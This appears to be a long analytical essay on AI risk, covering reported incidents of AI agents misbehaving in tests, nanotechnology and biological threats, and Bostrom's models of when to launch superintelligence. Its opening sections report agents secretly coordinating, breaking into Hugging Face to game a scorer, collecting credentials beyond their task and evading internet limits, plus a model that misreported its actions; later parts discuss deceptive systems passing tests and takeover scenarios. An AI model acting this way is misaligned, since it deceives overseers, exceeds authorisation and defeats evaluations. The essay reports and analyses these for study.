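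OpenAI gave access to two investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had turned a shared software store into a message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

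METR's investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring program. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the models were looking for answers to the test, but the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flag for any task. A published paper about the test led them to expect that the program would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version did not make that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

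OpenAI puts much of the blame on rewards. During a training run that contributed to the main model, elaborate cheating became more common, and training then reinforced it. The goal was not badly written, since the instructions allowed the agents to use only the assigned flaw, and many noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

The secret communication seems closer to a mislearned goal. OpenAI thinks models learned to cooperate in exercises where this was allowed and carried the habit over to tasks where it wasn't. Both explanations come from OpenAI, and the outside investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training.

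As instrumental convergence would predict, some agents set aside their own tasks to gather passwords and access that might be useful later. But some also crashed or ended their own runs to get information for the other agents, which is hard to explain if they were protecting themselves or their own scores.

Some agents refused to take part on ethical grounds. Another reasoned that it should not harm real systems, then went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. This behaviour fits Amodei's description of messy, inconsistent systems better than the idea of a single-minded planner. The agents still did serious harm. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in.

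Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. His description is compatible with METR's findings. The machine in Russell's example also gives people tumours without aiming to hurt them.

OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards it uses for the public. In later tests, the instructions and surrounding software used in the public version of ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems.

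The investigation had limits. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, though the investigators said it had disclosed any removals that mattered to their conclusions.

The break-in is strong evidence that capable agents sometimes knowingly go beyond their task, even when the instructions are clear, but it is much weaker evidence about a superintelligence with lasting goals. The agents were pursuing a test score for a few days, and the investigators did not study whether they would have done anything worse.

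### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model had shown more deception than its predecessor. At times it failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

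Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that the model had also improved by becoming less "lazy" when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI faced a trade-off between making it persistent and keeping it within its limits. The same trade-off would arise in medicine. An AI searching for a cancer drug has to keep going through hundreds of failed experiments, but it must stop when the obstacle is a safety rule or a patient's refusal.

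It is unclear whether newer models generally stay within their limits better or worse than older ones. OpenAI reported that the earlier GPT-6 Astra did so better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to Mint, the UK government's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised software supply-chain attacks in simulations. Both findings could be right, because carrying out an attack takes skill as well as willingness.

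OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra's problems before release, which is some evidence that developers can catch bad behaviour in time. But the press reports give no failure rates, so outsiders can't judge how serious the problems were. Deception also makes later tests less reliable, because a model that misreports its actions may hide the faults testers are looking for.

On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions during training and consulted a public chatbot. According to Mint, this was not GPT-6.1 Astra. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI was able to stop this agent, and eventually the ones in July, so neither incident shows what would happen if people could not stop an AI.

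## How the tools of the cure could do harm

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could damage only computer systems, but an AI that could cure cancer would know how to get something into the body and change what cells do there. If it had the wrong goal, it might use that knowledge against people who tried to stop it, and a person who controlled it might do the same.

Most treatments that act on cells would do harm if they acted on the wrong ones or in the wrong way. The T cells that attacked a cancer patient's lungs did so by mistake. A chromallocyte that could install corrected chromosomes could also install faulty ones. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, at an American drug company, reported that when they set their drug-design software to look for poisons, it proposed 40,000 probably toxic molecules in under six hours. Some were known chemical weapons. The researchers made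 none of the molecules, and a computer design for a weapon, like one for a medicine, is still far from a finished product.

### Runaway replicators

In *Engines of Creation*, the book that made the hopes for nanotechnology famous, Drexler also warned that machines able to copy themselves from common materials might escape. He wrote that artificial "plants" could crowd out real ones, and that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. People came to call this scenario "grey goo".

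Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, calculated how fast self-copying nanorobots could consume all living things ("ecophagy" means eating the environment). The simplest suitable machine he could imagine would have about 70 million atoms and copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed the copying, one such machine could turn the carbon in all living things into copies of itself in about two hours.

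Heat would limit how fast self-replicating machines could convert living matter into copies of themselves. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machines releases about 100 megajoules. Life on Earth weighs roughly 5 quadrillion kilograms, so converting all of it would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. Spread over 20 months, that is about 5% of the energy that arrives as sunlight, enough to warm the planet's surface by about 4°C. Faster machines would warm it more, and if they completed their last doubling in less than about 12 days, they would raise the average surface temperature above the boiling point of water and cook the material they were consuming.

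To keep the average temperature at 27°C, the machines would have to slow down after converting only 0.001% of living matter. They would then need about seven more months to finish.

Some ingredients would also run short. The machine designs that Freitas examined are 4% to 8% sulphur by weight, while the human body is about 0.2% sulphur. Collecting enough sulphur could make each copy take up to 41 times as long to build.

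Freitas concluded that people could detect such machines early, but that helps only if somebody is watching and can stop them. The 20-month figure also depends on the machines wasting energy. Drexler thought that a thousandth of the energy might be enough in theory, which would cut the time to about 14 hours. Freitas knew of no design that efficient, and living things, after billions of years of evolution, use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they take in.

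He thought an accident was highly unlikely, because a machine that could digest almost any living thing would take a long and deliberate effort to design. He considered a deliberate attack harder to deal with, and proposed constant monitoring backed by large stocks of protective nanorobots. Bill Joy, who co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, objected that such a shield might itself attack the living world, and wanted researchers to give up this kind of work. Freitas and Merkle answered in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that a ban would fail, and would mainly hold back the responsible groups who might build defences.

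Drexler had by then come to prefer fixed factories, and in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing needs no free-living replicators. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) summarised their argument that systems that do not copy themselves are simpler and more efficient. A machine fixed inside a factory gets its power, materials and instructions from outside, so it cannot run wild any more than an office printer can. A replicator living outdoors would have to carry all of these with it, at great cost and for no commercial benefit. Drexler complained that fear of grey goo had distracted from more serious matters, such as competition between countries.

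This is a good reason to think an accident is unlikely, but it does not rule out someone deliberately building a replicator or using the factory to make ordinary weapons in huge numbers.

### A superintelligence with molecular machines

Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to build such machines deliberately. In a scenario he has described for more than a decade, it starts with machines made of protein and uses each generation to build a better one, until it has diamondoid machines that copy themselves. It would then no longer need human workers, money or factories, and could kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound, because a mind much cleverer than ours would use either this plan or a better one.

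The most detailed criticism is *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. It follows the research programme that Freitas and Merkle began in the early 2000s, hoping to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Nearly everyone involved did calculations, and the one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, abandoned diamond after ten months. According to titotal, only one group had ever seen the atoms on the relevant diamond surface, so experimenters could not tell whether a reaction had worked.

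titotal guessed that at the 2023 pace Drexler's factories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. The review also called the field "fairly dead", which looks too pessimistic after CBN's experiments on silicon.

Titotal did not expect AI to remove the delay either. A computer can play 100,000 games of Go in a minute, but in a laboratory somebody has to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment failed. Accurate simulations can take days or weeks. An AI could use robots to do the experiments, but it would first have to build the robotic laboratory without nanotechnology. One commenter replied that an AI could wait for months if nobody noticed what it was doing.

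The review covers roughly the next decade, on the assumption that AI does not rapidly improve itself. Yudkowsky rejects that assumption, so the two sides disagree at least as much about AI as about chemistry. titotal gives good reasons to doubt that an early system could launch a surprise nanotechnology attack on the world. The review has much less on what a superintelligence could do with decades and its own laboratories.

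Other critics doubt that an artificial replicator could outdo living things. It would have to take in material from a wet, dirty world while keeping its dry machinery clean, and many of its reactions would need molecules that bend, as enzymes do. A replicator with a diamond shell would also need a way to open the shell or build a new one. A commenter on *For FAI*, a 2013 forum post by a materials scientist, quotes a physics professor as saying that bacteria are already grey goo.

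If a single gut bacterium and its descendants kept doubling every 20 minutes, they would outweigh all life on Earth after about 34 hours. In practice, viruses, other microbes and immune cells attack them, and they run out of food. Any replicator could run out of food, but one made of diamond might escape natural enemies, which might be unable to recognise it or break it down. The critics' engineering objections are therefore stronger than the comparison with bacteria.

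### Takeover without nanotechnology

*For FAI* was written by a materials scientist who was convinced that a superintelligence could take control of the Earth. Such an AI could manipulate people, rig elections and plan better than human institutions. Adding nanotechnology to this scenario makes it less likely, because two uncertain technologies must then work, and puts off readers who know some physics.

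*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* offers engineered organisms and robot factories that copy themselves as two other replacements for nanorobots. It cites an estimate that such a factory could copy itself in about five weeks. At that rate, one factory would become a million in 20 doublings, or about two years. A commenter thought that even a machine shop would need around five years to make most of its own equipment. At that rate, 20 doublings would take a century. Either way, people would notice the factories. Another commenter concluded that an AI that depended on them would therefore have every reason to seem helpful and trustworthy until they could run without people. This commenter was pleased that Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Soares had dropped his long focus on exotic nanotechnology.

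Readers of titotal's review disagreed about whether the weakness of Yudkowsky's favourite example, nanotechnology, should make anyone less worried. It should make people slightly less worried, because it leaves a superintelligence with fewer routes to power. If a superintelligence had five independent routes, each with a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 67%. Without the nanotechnology route, it would be 59%.

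### Biology is nearer

Germs already copy themselves, spread from person to person and get past the immune system, so someone who wanted to cause a catastrophe with them would not have to invent a new kind of machine. This is why AI developers test whether their models could help someone make or use biological weapons.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records a change in its wording. The threshold used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires that a model could stand in for world-leading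 specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. The new wording seems to set a higher threshold, although Anthropic calls the change a clarification.

In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the old wording, that might have been enough to cross the threshold.

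In July Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5, CB-1 but not CB-2. It judged that a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, could give limited, though uncertain, help to people otherwise unable to make such weapons. It also decided that the later Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of the public evidence, noted that this decision depended heavily on tests that take a lot of human work. Such tests are hard to repeat for every new model.

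These are mostly a company's judgements of its own products. The trial in which AI gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory is more independent, but nobody appears to have published a similar trial using 2026 models.

The biological danger most like grey goo is the mirror-image bacterium. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life builds its proteins and DNA from the same set of forms. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite set. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating mirror cells, warned in *Science* that nobody should make one. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond to a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and microbes that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. The scientists feared lethal infections in people,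 animals and plants on a scale that nobody could reverse.

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria thought they were at least a decade away and would take a large effort to build. Such bacteria might also struggle to find food, because many nutrients would have the wrong form, though the scientists expected that they could live on nutrients that are identical to their mirror images. No one can safely test this by making one. But the warning is much less speculative than the grey goo scenario, since a mirror cell would use the same chemistry as an ordinary one.

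The body's enzymes can hardly break down single mirror molecules, so these could serve as long-lasting drugs. The scientists wanted research on them to continue, because a drug molecule cannot copy itself.

### Do benefit and danger arrive together?

Anyone who expects AI to produce medical nanorobots in the 2030s should expect dangerous ones at about the same time. Doubts about one also apply to the other. For example, if slow experiments would delay an AI trying to build weapons, they would also delay Kurzweil's cure for ageing.

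Grey goo is a partial exception, because respirocytes and microbivores would not copy themselves or operate outdoors. Someone can believe, without contradiction, that a factory could make medical nanorobots and that a free-living replicator is close to impossible.

Clinical trials create a gap in the other direction, because they delay treatments but not attacks. The times in the table are illustrative, except for the seven years, which is the upper end of the FDA's figures for trials and review.

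| Years to design and make the device | Years of trials and review | Harmful use possible after | Treatment available after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7 | 30 years | 37 years |
| 3 | 7 | 3 years | 10 years |
| 3 | 1 | 3 years | 4 years |

Faster design brings both dates forward by 27 years, so only shorter trials close the seven-year gap between them. A treatment for injuries caused by an attack would usually need trials too.

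Harm is also easier because it requires less precision. A cancer treatment has to kill nearly every tumour cell and spare the rest of the body, while an attacker does not need to control which cells die. But an AI trying to overpower everyone would have a harder task than a terrorist trying to kill some people. Its weapon would have to work almost everywhere, the first time, without a large test that might reveal the plan. The AI might therefore need many experiments, even with no regulator to satisfy.

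The link between cure and harm is weakest for treatments that don't use nanorobots. Neither a drug nor an engineered T cell could start an epidemic. A drug cannot multiply, and although an engineered T cell can, another person's immune system would normally destroy it. The knowledge behind a treatment is harder to contain, because an AI that understood viruses well enough to use them to deliver a gene safely into T cells would also understand a good deal about how viruses infect people.

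## Weighing the risk for people alive today

Bostrom works out how much risk would be worth taking, for people alive now, to develop an AI that could end ageing or kill everyone. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we decide. In an online discussion of the paper, he said he would not call this the correct view overall, but thought its implications were worth knowing.

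Other writers have compared launching superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky heart surgery. Someone who refuses to play roulette stays healthy, but a heart patient who refuses the operation will die of the disease.

### Now or never

In the simplest version, people either launch superintelligence today or never launch it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, ageing stops and people live 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching gives the longer average life if

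(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance of failure. The two sides are equal when 1 − x is 40/1,400, or about 3%, so launching comes out ahead whenever x is below 97%.

If superintelligence cured some diseases but not ageing, it might add only 20 years of life. The condition would then be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest tolerable risk would fall to 33%.

These figures compare average lengths of life. Bostrom does not recommend a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

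Some readers on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom discussed the paper, called the 1,400 years arbitrary. The exact number matters less than it seems, because with 200 years the limit is still as high as 80%.

A better objection from the same discussion is that a failed launch could be worse than death, for example if a few people used the AI to enslave everyone else. The formula counts failure as zero years of life. If there were also a 10% chance of an outcome just bad enough to cancel out 1,400 good years, the tolerable chance of extinction would fall from 97% to 77%.

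### How long to wait

People could also launch later, after more safety research. Waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe, but some people die in the meantime. Bostrom uses these quantities to find the best time:

- p₀ is the chance that launching today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g), so a fall of 10% a year gives r = 0.105.
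- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.
- t is the number of years people wait.

The average remaining life is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. E(t) is largest at

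t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If this comes out negative, the best time is now.

The formula is easier to follow over a single year. Suppose the risk is 50% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. Launching now gives a person a 50% chance of a long life. After a year's wait, the risk is 45% and 97.5% of people are still alive, so the chance is about 54% (0.975 × 0.55) and waiting is better. If the risk starts at 5%, the chance is 95% now and only 93% after a year, so launching now is better.

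With safety improving by 10% a year, a starting risk of 20% calls for a wait of about 8 months, and a starting risk of 50% for about 9.4 years. Both waits end at the same level of risk, because t* is the moment when p₀e^(−rt) has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

which is about 19%. At that point another year of work would remove about two percentage points of risk, and about 2% of people would lose their chance of a long life by dying first.

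| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which waiting should end | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk | Wait from 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The first row is uncomfortable. If safety research is nearly useless, people should launch immediately at a 50% risk of extinction, because a year's work removes only half a percentage point of risk while 2.5% of people die. When research is very fast, the wait is short for a happier reason: the danger soon disappears. The longest waits come when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow. (One entry in the online version of Bostrom's table looks like a slip. For a 95% risk and progress of 1% a year it gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.)

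### Too many deaths

The 2.5% death rate is much too high for the near future. With about 8.3 billion people alive, it would mean roughly 570,000 deaths a day. Bostrom himself gives a figure of 170,000 a day in his introduction, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of humanity.

The two figures differ because he chose a constant death rate, 2.5% a year, that gives people an average of 40 more years. Few people die young and many die old, so this rate puts too many of the deaths in the next few years. A constant 0.75% would match this year's deaths, but people would then live another 133 years on average.

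This problem doesn't affect the now-or-never limit of 97%, which depends only on the averages, but it changes the timing a great deal. If m₀ is 0.75% and safety still improves by 10% a year, waiting should end when the risk falls to about 6% instead of 19%.

The next table also includes a death rate that starts at 0.75% and rises by about 3.8% a year as today's population ages, which gives an average remaining life of about 40 years. The first row is Bostrom's, and the other two come from his model with different death rates.

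| Yearly death rate | Wait from 5% risk | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, constant | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 0.75%, constant | None | 11 years | 20 years |
| 0.75%, rising | None | 8 years | 15 years |

The third row is the most realistic, though still rough. With a starting risk of 20%, it lengthens the best delay from a few months to about eight years. This is a serious correction to the claim that the best delays are usually short, at least for moderate risks and this speed of safety work.

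### Old and young

A single death rate for everyone also hides a conflict between generations. The next table applies the same reasoning to Americans of different ages, using 2024 death rates and safety progress of 10% a year. It assumes that a successful launch would give each of them 1,400 years of life.

| Age | Yearly chance of dying | Highest risk for now or never | Risk at which waiting should end |
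|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.08% | 96% | Under 0.1% |
| 45 | 0.32% | 97% | 2% |
| 65 | 1.5% | 99% | 12% |
| 85 | 10% | 99.5% | 48% |

People of all ages would accept nearly the same maximum risk if the only alternative were never to launch, but they differ greatly on when to launch. A self-interested 85-year-old would launch at a risk of 48%, while a 20-year-old has time to wait for a far safer system.

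Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait. Concern for relatives can favour launching earlier or later, since adults want their parents to live and grandparents want their grandchildren to. Someone who thinks 70 years is a full life and further years add little would want to wait longer. Bostrom rejects that view because old age would no longer mean illness. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

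People's views don't depend only on self-interest. Haggstrom, who is 58 and would gain more than most from an early success, calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But self-interest may influence the people in charge. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish decision-makers should accept a higher one. Binder concluded that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger, since these decision-makers could respond to a safer system by launching it sooner.

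### How much is a distant year worth?

The basic model treats a year of life in the distant future as exactly as valuable as one today, and 1,400 years of life as exactly 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom relaxes these assumptions one at a time.

**Discounting.** Some people care less about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as one today. The 1,400-year life is then worth about 33 of today's years, and the 40-year life about 18.

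**Quality of life.** Life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer. Bostrom's main example makes it twice as good.

Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Bostrom represents this risk aversion by raising the discounted years to the power 0.74, a figure based on studies of how people value length of life. Doubling a life then makes it only 1.67 times as good, so a person would refuse the coin flip, but would accept it if winning multiplied their remaining life by about 2.6.

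Each row of the table adds one change to the row above. The waits are Bostrom's and assume safety progress of 10% a year. The last three limits in the second column come from applying his assumptions to the now-or-never choice.

| Model | Highest risk for now or never | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
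| And life twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| And risk aversion | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lowers the 97% figure more than anything else does. At a discount rate of 3% a year, most of a 1,400-year life is too far in the future to add much value.

The prospect of a better life after the launch has a limited effect on timing, because the better that life would be, the more people lose if the launch fails. Even if it were infinitely good, people should wait while the risk of failure is above 34%, assuming a 3% discount rate and safety progress of 10% a year. Discounting favours an earlier launch in this case, because impatient people want the better life to begin sooner. Without discounting, they should wait until the risk falls to 19%.

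All of these waits use the 2.5% death rate, so they are probably too short.

### Hurry, then pause

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then study that system and use it to help with the research. Progress would slow again once they had solved the easier problems.

In one of his scenarios, the system already exists. Its risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years and 2% a year after that. A starting risk of 20% would fall to about 10% in the first 1.3 years. The best pause is 1.3 years for a starting risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%.

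If the system is still five years away and slower safety work continues until then, it is better in the model to get there faster. With a starting risk of 20%, the best strategy is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years earlier than planned. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

This result depends on the assumed burst of safety progress, and the 70% figure is only illustrative. The model also puts all the risk of an AI catastrophe at the moment of launch, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test. If a finished system could escape while researchers were studying it, people would have less reason to hurry towards that stage or stay in it for long. Bostrom does consider a world that becomes more dangerous once such systems exist. If the ordinary death rate doubles during the pause, the best pause for a starting risk of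 20% shrinks from 1.3 years to under seven months. Real pauses can also go wrong in ways that a calculation of the best dates leaves out, such as driving the work into secret programmes.

### Learning from tests

So far the decision-maker has known the risk exactly, but Bostrom also considers a case where the starting risk is uncertain. It could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely. Developers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment.

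Before any test, the average estimate of the risk is 50%. Ignoring the safety work, one pass lowers it to about 20% and one failure raises it to about 80%. But the tests are mainly good at exposing very risky systems. It would take many tests to distinguish a system with a 10% risk from one with a 20% risk, because the first passes 90% of the time and the second 80%.

With testing, the best policy is to launch sooner after passes and later after failures, rather than fix a date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and the risk rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%.

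Bostrom assumes that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail the test, but a deceptive system might recognise the test and behave well until the launch. If dangerous systems passed as often as safe ones, the estimate would stay at 50% after a pass. Tests also help only if the people in charge are willing to delay the launch after a failure.

### Wealth is a poor reason to gamble

In Bostrom's analysis, large risks are tolerable mainly because AI could lengthen life. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) shows that the tolerable risk is much smaller if AI only makes people richer. Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines an AI that raises consumption (roughly what people spend) by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year it is used. He stresses that these risk figures are invented.

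Whether people should use the AI, and for how long, depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number called relative risk aversion. When it is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, people should then use the AI for 40 years, accepting a 33% chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. When it is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they shouldn't use the AI at all in either case.

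Jones sets the value of a year of life in the United States at about six times a year's consumption. With risk aversion of 2, the wellbeing from one year is then 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. It is 6 today, 6.9 for someone ten times richer, and never more than 7. Infinite wealth would improve a year of life by only a sixth, so it can't justify much risk of losing all one's remaining years.

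In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk of extinction with a single risk when people first use the AI. He also considers an AI that halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Relative risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
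| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Each extra year of life gives a person another full year of wellbeing, whereas extra money adds less the more a person has. With Jones's discounting, a life is worth 50 years at the 1% death rate and about 67 years at the 0.5% rate. Halving the death rate would therefore justify a risk of about 25% (1 − 50/67) even if nobody became richer.

Jones's risk aversion of 2 applies to money, while Bostrom's much milder setting applies to years of life, so they disagree less than they appear to. Jones also counts people born later. When he discounts the future less and assumes both unlimited wealth and a halved death rate, the tolerable risk rises above 90%, partly because longer lives mean more people are alive at once.

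Anyone who thinks that even a superintelligence will not be able to cure ageing should therefore accept far less risk. With risk aversion of 2 or 3, faster growth alone justifies a risk of only 2% to 5%.

### Long life by another route

Several readers of Bostrom's paper objected that medicine might greatly extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom models eight scenarios for safety progress in detail, but never estimates how likely medicine is to do this.

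Bostrom does calculate how such a breakthrough would affect the best length of pause. If the ordinary death rate fell to 1/1,400 once a launchable system existed, the best pause when the initial risk is 50% would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3 in the scenario where that system exists now. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, it would be about 15 years. A longer pause could make sense even before the breakthrough arrived. For example, if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, Bostrom writes, they could wait 50 years for a safer launch with less risk of dying than they now face in ten.

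Including this possibility in the now-or-never choice takes two more probabilities. Let s be the chance that a superintelligence which stays under control actually delivers the 1,400-year life, and let q be the chance that people get it without superintelligence. Anyone who doesn't get it lives another 40 years. Launching then gives the longer average life if

x < 1 − (40 + 1,360q)/(40 + 1,360s)

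Bostrom's 97% is the case where s is 100% and q is zero. The other results in the table are not his.

| Chance that controlled superintelligence delivers long life (s) | No other route (q = 0) | 10% chance of another route | 25% chance of another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 87% | 73% |
| 80% | 96% | 84% | 66% |
| 50% | 94% | 76% | 47% |

A modest chance that a controlled AI fails to cure ageing barely changes the 97% limit, because even a 50% chance of living 1,400 years is far better than living 40. If clinical trials delayed the treatments until ten years after a successful launch, the limit would fall only to about 96%. The chance of curing ageing another way matters much more, because launching the AI would risk a long life that people might have had anyway.

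Nobody knows what q is. No drug has yet been shown to slow ageing in people, so q is close to zero for an 85-year-old. It is higher for a 20-year-old, because researchers have about 60 years to succeed. The two probabilities depend on the same biology, so both are low if ageing is very hard to treat. If Kurzweil is right that AI-designed drugs will bring escape velocity by about 2032, q is high for anyone likely to live that long, so people who believe him have less reason than most to accept a dangerous launch.

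## Future people and consent

On the person-affecting view that Bostrom takes in his 2026 paper, extinction is terrible because about 8.3 billion people would die early. On an impersonal view, it would also mean losing everyone who might have lived afterwards, which can justify a much longer wait.

### What a percentage point is worth

For people alive today, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 16 months. The cut would save an expected 83 million lives (1% of 8.3 billion), and about 62 million people die each year. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) also counts possible future people and puts the figure at more than 10 million years.

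He first estimated how many possible lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, more than 10 trillion possible lives are lost every second until humanity settles them. If computers built with Drexler's nanotechnology could run human minds as software, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. These estimates seem to favour settling space as fast as possible.

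Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the settled future lasts a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of it, while extinction loses all of it. One percentage point of extinction risk is therefore as bad as 10 million years of delay. This comparison depends on how long the future lasts but not on how many people live in it, because a larger population makes delay and extinction worse in the same proportion. If the future lasted only 10,000 years, one percentage point of risk would be as bad as a century of delay.

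The argument also assumes that most future lives are worth living, that each extra good life adds value however many there already are, and that a good life counts equally whenever it happens. Bostrom thinks the last two assumptions can be relaxed a little. They can't be relaxed far, because at a discount rate of 3% a year, cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only about four months.

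Even on the impersonal view, people should not delay the launch of a superintelligence forever. War or an engineered disease could end humanity in the meantime, and a superintelligence under human control might prevent that. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs these other dangers against the risk of the launch. The next table makes the same comparison for a launch risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. It uses invented yearly figures for the other dangers and assumes that a successful launch ends them.

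| Whose lives count | Yearly risk of extinction from other causes | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today (0.75% die each year) | None | 11 years | 6% |
| Everyone, over a billion years | None | 160 years | 1 in 100 million |
| Everyone, over a billion years | 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% |
| Everyone, over a billion years | 0.5% | 14 years | 4.5% |

The two views lead to similar dates if the world is dangerous enough. They differ most for someone who thinks humanity would be fairly safe without superintelligence.

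### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that estimates of this kind are far too high, for three reasons:

- **They use the total risk over all future time.** People today can change the risk only in their own period. For an even chance of surviving a billion years, humanity would need to keep the risk below about 1 in 14 million in every century.
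- **They ignore later dangers.** If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity will last only a few more centuries on average. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point then adds about five years to humanity's expected future.
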